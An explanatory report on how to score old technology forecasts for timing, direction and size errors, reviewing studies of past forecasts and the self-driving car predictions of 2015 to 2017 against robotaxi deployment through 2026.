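# Do technology forecasts fail more on timing than on direction?

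## What counts as a timing error, and what counts as a direction error?

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines, materials and techniques people will invent and when, how well these will perform, and how fast they will spread. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives a similar definition. Armies rely on such forecasts to choose which weapons to develop, manufacturers to plan factories, and hospitals to decide whether to buy a machine now or wait for the next generation.

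People who review old technology forecasts often conclude that the forecasters got the direction right and the date wrong. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern reread a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose members expected broadband and pocket-sized networked computers, and judged their expectations remarkably accurate but their timing off by years. Gwern also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said in 2014 of the technology ideas of the 1990s, "I think they were just early." The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own year-ahead predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. It describes the common problem in the misses as "Timing, more than direction," and gives examples, but doesn't count how many misses were timing errors.

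The claim that technology forecasts fail more on timing than on direction matters to anyone who acts on a forecast, because money and patience run out. Investors in Pets.com, an online pet shop of the dot-com boom, were right that Americans would buy dog food over the internet. Gwern points out that their shares still went to roughly zero, while Chewy, a later company in the same business, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021. If the claim is true, it makes sense to trust a forecast about what will happen but not about when. But if many forecast events never happen, people who follow that advice will wait for them in vain. The claim is also suspiciously easy to defend, since anyone whose forecast has failed so far can call it early.

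Forecasts from about 2013 to 2018 make a good test because they put dates on self-driving cars, solar power, 3D printing, cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) and machine learning, and many of those dates have passed as of December 2026. But the test is fair only if the definitions of timing and direction errors can't be changed afterwards.

### Events and quantities

Some forecasts name an event that either happens or does not, such as a company selling the first folding phone. Others name a quantity and a date, such as how many million electric bicycles will be on the road by 2020. Both kinds can be wrong about direction, timing or size, though the errors look a little different for each.

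| | Forecast of an event | Forecast of a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Direction error | The event never happens (or it does happen, after a forecast of "never") | The quantity moves the opposite way |
| Timing error | The event happens, but before or after the date | The quantity reaches the forecast level, but before or after the date |
| Size error | Possible only if the event has a scale: a launch of 100 units instead of 10,000 | The quantity moves the way forecast, but by a very different amount |

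The technology columnist David Pogue made a clear direction error about an event when he wrote in the *New York Times* in 2006 that Apple would "probably never" bring out a mobile phone. Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007. Pogue later conceded that the prediction was wrong but defended his reasoning, which was that Steve Jobs would never tolerate the control that phone carriers then had over handsets. The State of AI Report made a direction error about a quantity when it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which did not happen. The report calls this its worst recent miss.

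A forecast that a quantity will rise is hard to classify when the quantity goes flat, because it has barely moved in either direction. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored the records of well-known futurists and noticed that Alvin Toffler tended to name a trend as important and likely to continue just as it was about to stop. One workable rule is to call the miss a size error while the quantity stays at or above its starting value, and a direction error once it drops below.

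A size error also needs a cut-off. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when they reached only 36%, and counts it as partly realised. Hardly anyone would fault a forecaster for that gap, though almost everyone would object to a forecast that was out by a factor of ten. Scorers have to choose a cut-off somewhere in the wide range between these two errors, and honest scorers will choose differently.

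### The milestone decides the verdict

The verdict on a forecast often depends on its milestone, the exact event the forecaster named. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as realised, because somebody had built one. A forecast that they will be commonplace by 2010 remains unrealised. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) separates five claims that forecasters tend to treat as one: that a technology is technically feasible, that someone has demonstrated a prototype, that users have put it into operation, that customers have adopted it, and that it has had an economic effect at scale.

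Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster writes "laundry-folding robots by 2020". A company demonstrates one in 2020 and sells the first in 2024, and at the end of 2026 one home in a thousand has one. The forecast was on time for the demonstration, four years too early for the first sale, and far off for mass use. Its defenders can accurately cite the demonstration, while its critics can just as accurately cite how few homes have the robots.

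Researchers who score old forecasts have to decide what counts as a technology arriving. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. They counted a technology as having arrived if someone in the developed world had built a system and either qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. They did not require success in real missions, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. This standard is reasonable for a question about technology, but it is lenient, because one qualified system is enough. Another study they describe asked when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, a level that many qualified prototypes never approach.

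The best protection is to take the milestone from the forecaster's own words and fix it before looking at the outcome. Where the words are vague, a scorer can at least interpret them consistently. Mullins used a written lexicon in which "soon" means one to five years, "significant" growth means more than 15%, and "in the future" is too vague to score. The numbers are arbitrary, but they are the same for every forecaster.

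### Measuring how late

Once the milestone is fixed, the stretch factor measures the timing error. It is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait:

$$\text{stretch factor} = \frac{\text{year it happened} - \text{year of the forecast}}{\text{year named} - \text{year of the forecast}}$$

If the forecast date for an event, set in 2014, is 2018 and the event happens in 2024, the stretch factor is 10/4 = 2.5, and the forecast was too early. If the forecast date is 2034 and the event happens in 2019, the stretch factor is 5/20 = 0.25, and the forecast was too late. The laundry robot's stretch factor is 1 for its demonstration and 9/5 = 1.8 for its first sale.

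Mullins also reports a simpler measure, the gap in years, but it makes short forecasts look better than they are. Suppose two events each happen five years late, one forecast two years ahead and the other 25. The first forecast has a stretch factor of 3.5 and was almost no help in deciding when to act, while the second has a stretch factor of 1.2 and was fairly accurate. More can go wrong over a longer horizon (the time between the making of a forecast and the date it names), so a fair measure allows larger errors there. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) did this by passing any forecast whose event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the named date. Mullins kept the rule, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event comes between 1997 and 2003, which means a stretch factor between 0.7 and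 1.3. Mullins admits that the 30% is a subjective choice. For forecasts of quantities, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) applies the same idea by rescaling the errors before comparing different horizons.

The ordinary average of stretch factors 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that forecasts tend to be too early. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1. Short forecast horizons can also turn small delays into large ratios. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, put the leading AI company's value at $500 billion by June. OpenAI had reached that value by October, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), so a four-month delay produced a stretch factor of about 3. The ratio also leaves out the length of the delay in years, which matters to a founder with three years of cash.

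The AI Futures Project uses the inverse of the stretch factor. Its forecasters estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which is a stretch factor of about 1.5 (1/0.65). Stretch factors can also be used to test popular sayings such as Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the law holds, stretch factors should tend to exceed 1 at short horizons and fall below 1 at long ones.

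### Turning a size error into years

For a growing quantity, size errors and timing errors are the same gap seen from two sides. On a chart of the quantity against time, the size error is the vertical distance between the forecast and the actual line, and the timing error is the horizontal distance. To get from one to the other, note that a quantity growing at a rate *g* is multiplied by (1 + *g*) every year. The number of years it needs to grow from the forecast value to the actual value is therefore

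$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{actual}/\text{forecast})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Dividing ln(actual/forecast) by ln(1 + annual growth rate) converts a forecast error into years. If a quantity grows 25% a year and the forecast is too low by a factor of 10, the forecast is 2.303/0.223, or about 10 years, behind. The same error equals 3.3 years if the quantity doubles annually and 47 years if it grows 5% a year, so "wrong by a factor of ten" means little without the growth rate. A negative result means the forecast ran ahead of events. The formula also works for falling prices, with a negative growth rate. If a price drops 20% a year and ends up at half the forecast, the forecast was about three years behind.

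The formula should use the actual growth rate, because the result then measures how early the forecast level arrived. Suppose a quantity starts at 100, and a forecaster expects it to grow 5% a year for ten years, but it grows 25% a year. The forecast for year ten is 163 and the actual figure is 931. With the actual rate, the gap is 7.8 years, because the quantity passed 163 a little after year two, a stretch factor of about 0.2. With the forecast rate, the gap is almost 36 years, which is also correct but measures how much longer the forecaster's own curve would need to reach 931.

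The conversion assumes fairly steady growth. If the quantity has stalled, *g* is zero, the formula divides by zero, and no number of years will close the gap.

### Forecasts that are still open

An open forecast is one whose date has passed without the event, which may still happen. A panel that judged 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, had a grade for these. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports, the five-point scale ran from "Bingo" down to "What?", with "Not Yet" kept apart from "Oops". (Telling late from never is a problem of its own.)

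Open forecasts distort any average of timing errors because an event that has not happened has no date to compare with the forecast. In Mullins's sample, only 236 of 423 forecasts had come true and so had a measurable timing error. The rest count as failures in the success rate but are left out of the averages, though they presumably include the longest delays. An open forecast still has a minimum timing error. Mass use of the laundry robot was forecast in 2015 for 2020 and had not happened by the end of 2026, so its stretch factor is at least 11/5 = 2.2, and this minimum rises each year until mass use arrives.

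### Forecasts with probabilities

Careful forecasters give probabilities, which Mullins converted to yes-or-no predictions. Mullins counted 60% or more as "will happen" and 40% or less as "will not", and discarded anything in between. This treats forecasts of 60% and 99% the same, but the Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 99% scores 0.98.

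Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. Muehlhauser reads them as expecting 90 to 95 of their 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, but the panel judged about 45 of the forecasts accurate. If they had assigned 90% to every item, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to each.

The score for a single date, though, is the same whether the event comes late or never comes. A forecaster who gave 90% to "by 2020" scores 0.81 in either case. Asking for probabilities at several dates solves this. If the event came in 2022, a forecaster who had given 20% by 2015, 50% by 2020 and 80% by 2025 averages 0.11. One who had given 90%, 95% and 99% averages 0.57, and nearly all of that penalty comes from the two early dates, as expected for a timing error.

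### Forecasts, scenarios and promises

All of this applies to forecasts, which are statements about what will happen. A conditional scenario is a statement about what would happen if certain assumptions held. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, builds its yearly *World Energy Outlook* on scenarios, and its *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025) states that none of the three main ones is a forecast. Headline writers still presented one of them, the Current Policies Scenario, as a forecast. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025) contrasts those headlines with the agency's own wording, "not a forecast or a prediction". Kahn and Wiener made the same distinction in 1967 for what they called surprise-free projections, which might be the most likely of a thousand possible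 futures and still very unlikely.

When a scenario's assumptions did not hold, a wrong number should not count against the modellers. But people who plan around a scenario suffer the full effect of its errors either way, so it is also fair to score it as a forecast, as long as the scorer says so. Scorers sometimes leave out the conditions. Kott and Perconti shortened forecasts such as "if research on Z goes well, X will be available by 2020" to "X will be available by 2020". This made the forecasts possible to score, but it held forecasters to a stronger claim than they had made.

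A promise is a statement by someone who can help bring the event about and who usually gains if others believe it. New Space Economy notes that companies publish market forecasts to raise money and that government agencies publish roadmaps to align budgets. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) advises asking who stands to benefit if a prediction is believed. This is a reason to separate promises from outsiders' forecasts, but not to ignore them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI predictions with 18 months of progress and concluded that reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well, a stretch factor between 1 and 3.

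Vanston argues in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. Under the definitions above, a warning that proved wrong because people heeded it is a direction error, so a count of direction errors may include a few of the most useful forecasts.

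## What have studies of large sets of past technology forecasts found?

The biggest checks of old forecasts come from one team. In 2011 the Tauri Group, an American analytics firm that later became Bryce Space and Technology, tested about 300 published technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Fye and colleagues published the results. According to New Space Economy, Carie Mullins enlarged the set in 2012. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. In 2018 Mullins ran another round, which covered only horizons of ten years or more but added forecasts about population, the economy and natural resources.

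Other researchers have used smaller samples and different rules. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) assembled a panel of eight people to judge Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists about the military technology of 2020, and Luu graded the predictions of famous futurists.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as a success | Result |
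|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 435, made between 1964 and 2000 | The same | 35% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average panel rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | A working system exists by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
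| Luu | Published predictions of well-known futurists | Luu's own judgment | 3%, 7% and 10% for the three with enough gradable predictions |

Much of the spread in these results comes from differences in scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 expects a weapon by 2020, and an army fields it in 2005. The forecast fails under the Tauri team's rule, which requires the weapon to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would give it full marks, because they ask only whether the weapon exists by 2020. They describe their 0.76 as far higher than the 0.14 that Fye and colleagues found at long horizons, but the two scores measure different things.

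Success rates also depend on which documents a study includes. The Tauri team used the same 30% rule in both studies, but technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded 14% of the time in the earlier study, while those ten years or more ahead succeeded 37% of the time in the 2018 study. Within the 2018 study, forecasts from NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time, and those from a 1964 study by RAND, an American research organisation, only 16%.

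### Late, early or never

The 2018 data allow a rough test of whether forecasts fail more on timing than on direction. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 came true inside the allowed window, 96 came true outside it, and 187 had not come true when the team checked. (The 248 that came true are the 236 dated events in Mullins's main sample plus 12 extreme cases that the statistical analysis left out.) About a third of the 283 failures therefore came true outside the window, and the other two thirds had not come true.

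That counts against the idea that forecasters mostly get the direction right, but the 187 include several kinds of forecast. Some are forecasts of quantities that may have moved the right way without reaching the stated level, which would be an error of size. Some are forecasts that a state of affairs would continue, and the team did not look for a date if it had ended. Others are open forecasts, which were often long overdue, since half of the 16 documents have the year 2000 in their titles. Only 128 of the 435 forecasts concern technology, so the split for technology alone could be different.

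Kahn and Wiener's list supports the same conclusion. According to Albright's summary, more than 55% of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. Three of the four worst-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. These forecasts seem wrong about more than timing. The list also can't show whether an innovation arrived earlier than expected, because it gave a single deadline, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 scores as well as one that arrived in 1999.

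Muehlhauser returned to the same list in 2016 but did not grade it again, because he thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that a second grading would add little. The closest thing to an independent check is Mullins's grading of 32 forecasts from the same book, including some on population and the labour force. Twelve (38%) succeeded, under a rule that also penalised forecasts of events that happened earlier than predicted.

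### Who is good at "whether" and who is good at "when"

Fye and colleagues coded each forecast for nine attributes, including its method, its horizon, the maturity and complexity of the technology, and the type of publication. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert judgment produced the most forecasts of events that happened at all, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

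This conclusion did not hold in the 2018 sample. If it had, planners could use specialists to predict what is coming and trend lines to predict when. The table below leaves out the 12 extreme cases and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Events that happened | Successes | Average miss, in years | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | 19 of 58 (33%) | 17% | 10.1 | 6.3 years too late |
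| Games and scenarios | 64 of 128 (50%) | 31% | 6.7 | 0.8 years too late |
| Models | 63 of 107 (59%) | 38% | 5.0 | 1.4 years too late |
| Qualitative trends | 25 of 36 (69%) | 42% | 7.3 | 0.4 years too late |
| Quantitative trends | 52 of 78 (67%) | 49% | 5.4 | 0.6 years too soon |

In Mullins's sample, experts did worst at predicting both whether and when events would happen. Only a third of the events they forecast had happened, compared with two thirds of those forecast from numerical trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the result may reflect that panel rather than experts in general. Together, the two studies suggest that trends help predict when an event will happen, but they conflict on which forecasters better predict whether it will happen.

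For events forecast ten or more years ahead, the average miss across all methods was about six years in either direction. With early and late misses offsetting each other, the average error was about one year too late. From this, Mullins concluded that forecasts are as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, as Fye and colleagues had found earlier.

The sample probably understates how prone forecasts are to predicting events too early, for two reasons. The average excludes the 187 unrealised forecasts, and some events in the data had already happened when the forecaster wrote. The RAND panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. In five of the 12 extreme cases, the event is dated before the forecast was made. Such cases reflect the forecaster's ignorance of the event or a misread forecast, but they count as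 events that happened sooner than predicted. Mullins left out the extreme cases but may have kept milder ones of the same kind.

### Is a third any good?

To put the success rate of about 35% in context, Mullins estimated how often random guesses would be right. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any one of 59 years, which is the longest horizon allowed plus the largest error allowed. A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens within three years of the named year, a window of seven years, so a guess would be right 7/59 of the time, or 12%. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window, so a guess would be right 32% of the time. Averaged over every horizon from one to 36 years, guesses would be right 21% of the time.

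That benchmark is too low for this sample, which has no horizons under ten years, so it is fairer to compare forecasts with guesses at similar horizons. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times as often as guesses. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded 37% of the time, not much more often than guesses at 30 years, which succeeded 32% of the time. Mullins found no significant difference in success between short and long horizons within the sample, but the allowed error grows from three years at a ten-year horizon to nine at 30, so predicted dates could become less accurate at longer horizons even if the success rate stays the same.

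Mullins also concluded that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, though expert judgment scored 17%, compared with 21% for guessing. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against that assumption. Failing to find such evidence for a small group of forecasts does not show that they were better than guesses.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, also found this comparison unconvincing, despite having commissioned the 2018 study. One complaint is that nobody asked ordinary educated people for the same predictions, or extended a simple trend line, when the original forecasts were made. Without such a baseline, a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy, like predicting that world population will stay above five billion.

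### Why computing forecasts did better

Most of the studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Albright reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against less than about 50% in all other fields. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data.

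Kott and Perconti found the same pattern in military forecasts. They took their 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. The informational statements, which covered sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control, scored 0.87 on average. The physical ones, which covered weapons, protection and vehicles, scored 0.65, and the difference is statistically significant. The lowest category, weapons that strike targets in plain view, scored 0.50.

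Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications had already been growing more capable and cheaper for some time, so anyone who expected these trends to continue could see what they would make possible. This accounts for accuracy about direction better than accuracy about timing, because falling costs eventually make many applications affordable, but the date depends on how fast costs fall.

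### Lenient judges and vague words

Every study of past forecasts depends on someone deciding whether the predicted events happened, and these judgments can vary widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu scored an archived copy of the list Diamandis had cited at 7%. Both had the same facts, so the gap comes from how strictly each interpreted the wording of the predictions.

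Forecasters who grade themselves tend to report high accuracy. On the blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines estimated that about 67% of his and his colleagues' forecasts were accurate. He described rereading Albright's much lower result as cold water in the face. Albright's independent panel was a safer judge, but its members differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but not about the much vaguer "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

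Luu's study has the opposite weakness, since it relied on a single strict marker. Luu took the sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, rather than choosing people whose records were already familiar. All of them did badly, but bold forecasters may be more likely to become famous than sober ones, and several had made too few testable predictions for Luu to calculate a percentage. Luu added a comparison group from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50% correct) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%), and admitted that this choice could be biased. Caplan's perfect score came largely from betting against other people's rash predictions.

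One of Kurzweil's forecasts shows how an error in direction can look like an error in timing. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Fifteen years later, in 2016, the forecast date for unbounded life expectancy was 2029, so the wait had grown from ten years to 13. Luu points out that Kurzweil also overstated the current gain, putting it at almost half a year per year when it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

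Even a careful judge can't always resolve vague wording. Muehlhauser calls some forecasts in the 2018 data too imprecise, including one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the internet's precursors qualify, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. The Tauri team needed moderate or heavy interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it verified. It also dropped about 43% of the assessable forecasts for lack of time or good evidence, which favours subjects on which someone keeps statistics.

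Kott and Perconti acknowledged similar problems. Between four and ten assessors scored each statement, and when they disagreed, the researchers chose the prevailing view, giving special weight to the most knowledgeable assessors. The assessors were civilian employees of the US Army, and both researchers worked for its research laboratory, so nobody involved was a complete outsider. On the other hand, the researchers published their scores in 2018, two years before most of the forecasts fell due, which may have lowered some scores by a point.

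They also tried a looser measure that comes close to testing direction alone. They counted a forecast as right if it named an area that had seen significant advances and still attracted active research, whether or not the forecast system existed. By that measure, 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) were right. The gap between 89% and the average score of 0.76 is only weak evidence that forecasts had the right direction but the wrong date, because active research shows only that engineers still consider a goal worth pursuing, and they can pursue a goal for decades without reaching it.

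### What the samples leave out

None of the forecasts in the 2018 data said that something would not happen, so the data exclude direction errors like Pogue's about the iPhone. A few of Kott and Perconti's statements are negative, such as the forecast that armies would have no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente, in which experts in 1981 expected nine developments to occur by 2011 and nine others not to. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right, while random guessing would get nine right on average.

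Technologies that nobody forecast are a larger omission. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of them a profound limitation of their own work and of the wider literature. A sample of published forecasts can show how often predicted technologies fail to appear, but not how often technologies appear that nobody had predicted.

### Forecasting costs with a random walk

Cost forecasts avoid some of these problems because a price series leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "wide access". In *How predictable is technological progress?*, the economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a simple cost-forecasting method on dozens of technologies.

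They work with the logarithm of cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their model is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year *t*, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and $n_t$ is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from drawing a trend line through the data, since a trend line assumes that a cost knocked off course will return to the line. In a random walk next year's change starts from wherever the cost is now, so shocks accumulate.

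To forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead, take the average yearly change over the last *m* years, multiply it by $\tau$, and add it to today's log cost. The result can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will push the cost around, and the estimated drift may be wrong because it comes from only a few years. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's yearly noise squared, is

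$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast is. The fraction in front accounts for the noise also being estimated. With five years of past data, a typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly noise at one year ahead, 7.7 times at ten years and 14 times at 20.

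Farmer and Lafond checked this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They did this from every possible starting year for 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, televisions, beer and DNA sequencing, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, probably because shocks persist, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. When they added a term for this persistence, the model matched the errors well. They chose the strength of the term to fit the errors, so some of the match is automatic, but nothing guaranteed that a single value would fit all 20 horizons.

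After rescaling, the errors for all the technologies follow nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. Past errors on chemicals and computer chips can therefore be used to calculate error bars for forecasts of other technologies, as the researchers did for solar module prices. Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, and this noise increases roughly in line with the rate of improvement.

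That relation says something about timing errors. With 16 years of past data, the full model gives a typical ten-year error of about 5.8 times the yearly noise. Using Farmer and Lafond's fitted link between noise and speed, and turning the errors into years of progress, gives approximately the following:

| Yearly fall in cost | Typical size error after 10 years | The same error in years |
|---|---|---|
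| 3% | A factor of 1.3 | 8 |
| 10% | A factor of 1.7 | 6 |
| 40% | A factor of 10 | 5 |

The fastest technologies have by far the largest size errors and the smallest timing errors. This may partly explain why forecasts about computers did well in the other studies. When costs fall by 40% a year, even a large misjudgment of what an application needs delays it by only a few years. The figures also fit the Tauri team's results. If a ten-year forecast is typically off by about six years, roughly two in five should land within three years of the right date, and 49% of the quantitative trend forecasts in the 2018 sample succeeded.

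At long horizons, the model has a slight tendency to predict faster progress than occurs, which makes its forecasts too early. This bias is not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. It is significant beyond that, but fewer technologies have records long enough to test it, so a handful of cases could be responsible.

The choice of technologies also relies on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. No forecaster could have known this at the start. Dropping them made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it removes most of the direction errors before the test begins. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data, and they note that for several decades forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low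 by a factor of about three.

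## How did the self-driving car forecasts of 2015 to 2017 turn out?

The large studies mostly cover forecasts made before 2000, and scorers often had to guess what vague wording meant. Self-driving car forecasts made from 2015 to 2017 are easier to score because many named a product, a year and a level of automation.

The Society of Automotive Engineers defines the levels of driving automation. At level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when the car asks. A level 4 car never needs a driver to take over, though it may work only in certain areas and weather, while a level 5 car works anywhere.

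### What the companies promised

In *Lyft Co-Founder*, John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, forecast in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. He expected self-driving cars on fixed routes in 2017, on any route at up to 25 miles per hour in 2018, and fully autonomous rides in 2021 or 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. Kokalitcheva (2016) noted in *Lyft's President Says Car Ownership Will 'All But End' in U.S. Cities* that all this depended on regulation moving as fast as the technology.

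Ford (2016) announced that it intended to have a high-volume level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. BMW Group (2016), with the chip maker Intel and the camera-software company Mobileye, promised to bring "highly and fully automated driving" into series production by 2021, which would also make self-driving fleets possible.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. He gave new dates as the old ones passed. In March 2017 he expected people to be able to sleep in a moving Tesla in about two years, and in April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

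The consulting firm McKinsey was more careful. It forecast that fully autonomous cars were unlikely to go on sale before 2020, but could account for up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 once companies and regulators had solved the remaining problems. The World Economic Forum's *How long until we're driving electric cars?* reported this in January 2016. In a 2017 report, McKinsey expected level 4 cars to appear within five years, at first only in limited areas.

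### Eighteen forecasts due, none fulfilled

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, reviews forecasts about driverless cars every January. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a chart of 20 public predictions by industry executives, which Brooks (2023) dates to March 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, on time or late.

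Eighteen failures in a row is far worse than the older record. If each forecast had independently had the 35% chance of success that Mullins found, the probability of that result would be about 1 in 2,300. But the forecasts were not independent, because the executives were watching the same demonstrations, competing for the same investors and reading each other's announcements. The 18 misses are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones.

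The chart looks worse than the whole field for two other reasons. Brooks both chose and judged the predictions, using a strict definition of driverless. The executives were also making promises, which people tend to do when optimism benefits them. Some less ambitious forecasts did better. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a level 3 car on the market by 2020, and Gizmodo Australia reported that the car appeared in March 2021, three months late. The same article praised McKinsey's 2017 report, which had warned that testing level 4 cars might take years.

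### Driverless taxis in late 2026

By late 2026 people could ride in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but almost entirely as taxi passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, served five US cities at the end of 2025, and reached 14 in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Some services were not open to everyone at first. The general public could hail rides in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa from 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

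According to Bloomberg figures in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Waymo had at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. The fleet covered about 1,600 square miles. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles in late October.

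California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides, so its figures are the most reliable. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth was uneven because Waymo stopped using freeways from May until the end of July after safety incidents, and third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's. California has about 55% of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo gives about 2.8 million rides a month nationwide. Herger's guess of about 4 million therefore looks too high.

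Waymo's competitors are much smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025 its rides were free, but passengers had to apply first. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reported in mid-2026 that Zoox had expanded in San Francisco but was still "not really available to the public". Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each. Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, then cut the target to about 60. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis had either a person inside or a chase car behind.

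Driverless taxis also operate in China, where the search company Baidu runs them in several cities, as do the smaller firms Pony.ai and WeRide. A Baidu executive predicted in 2015 that the company would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, so Baidu, like its American counterparts, ended up with a different product from the one it had forecast.

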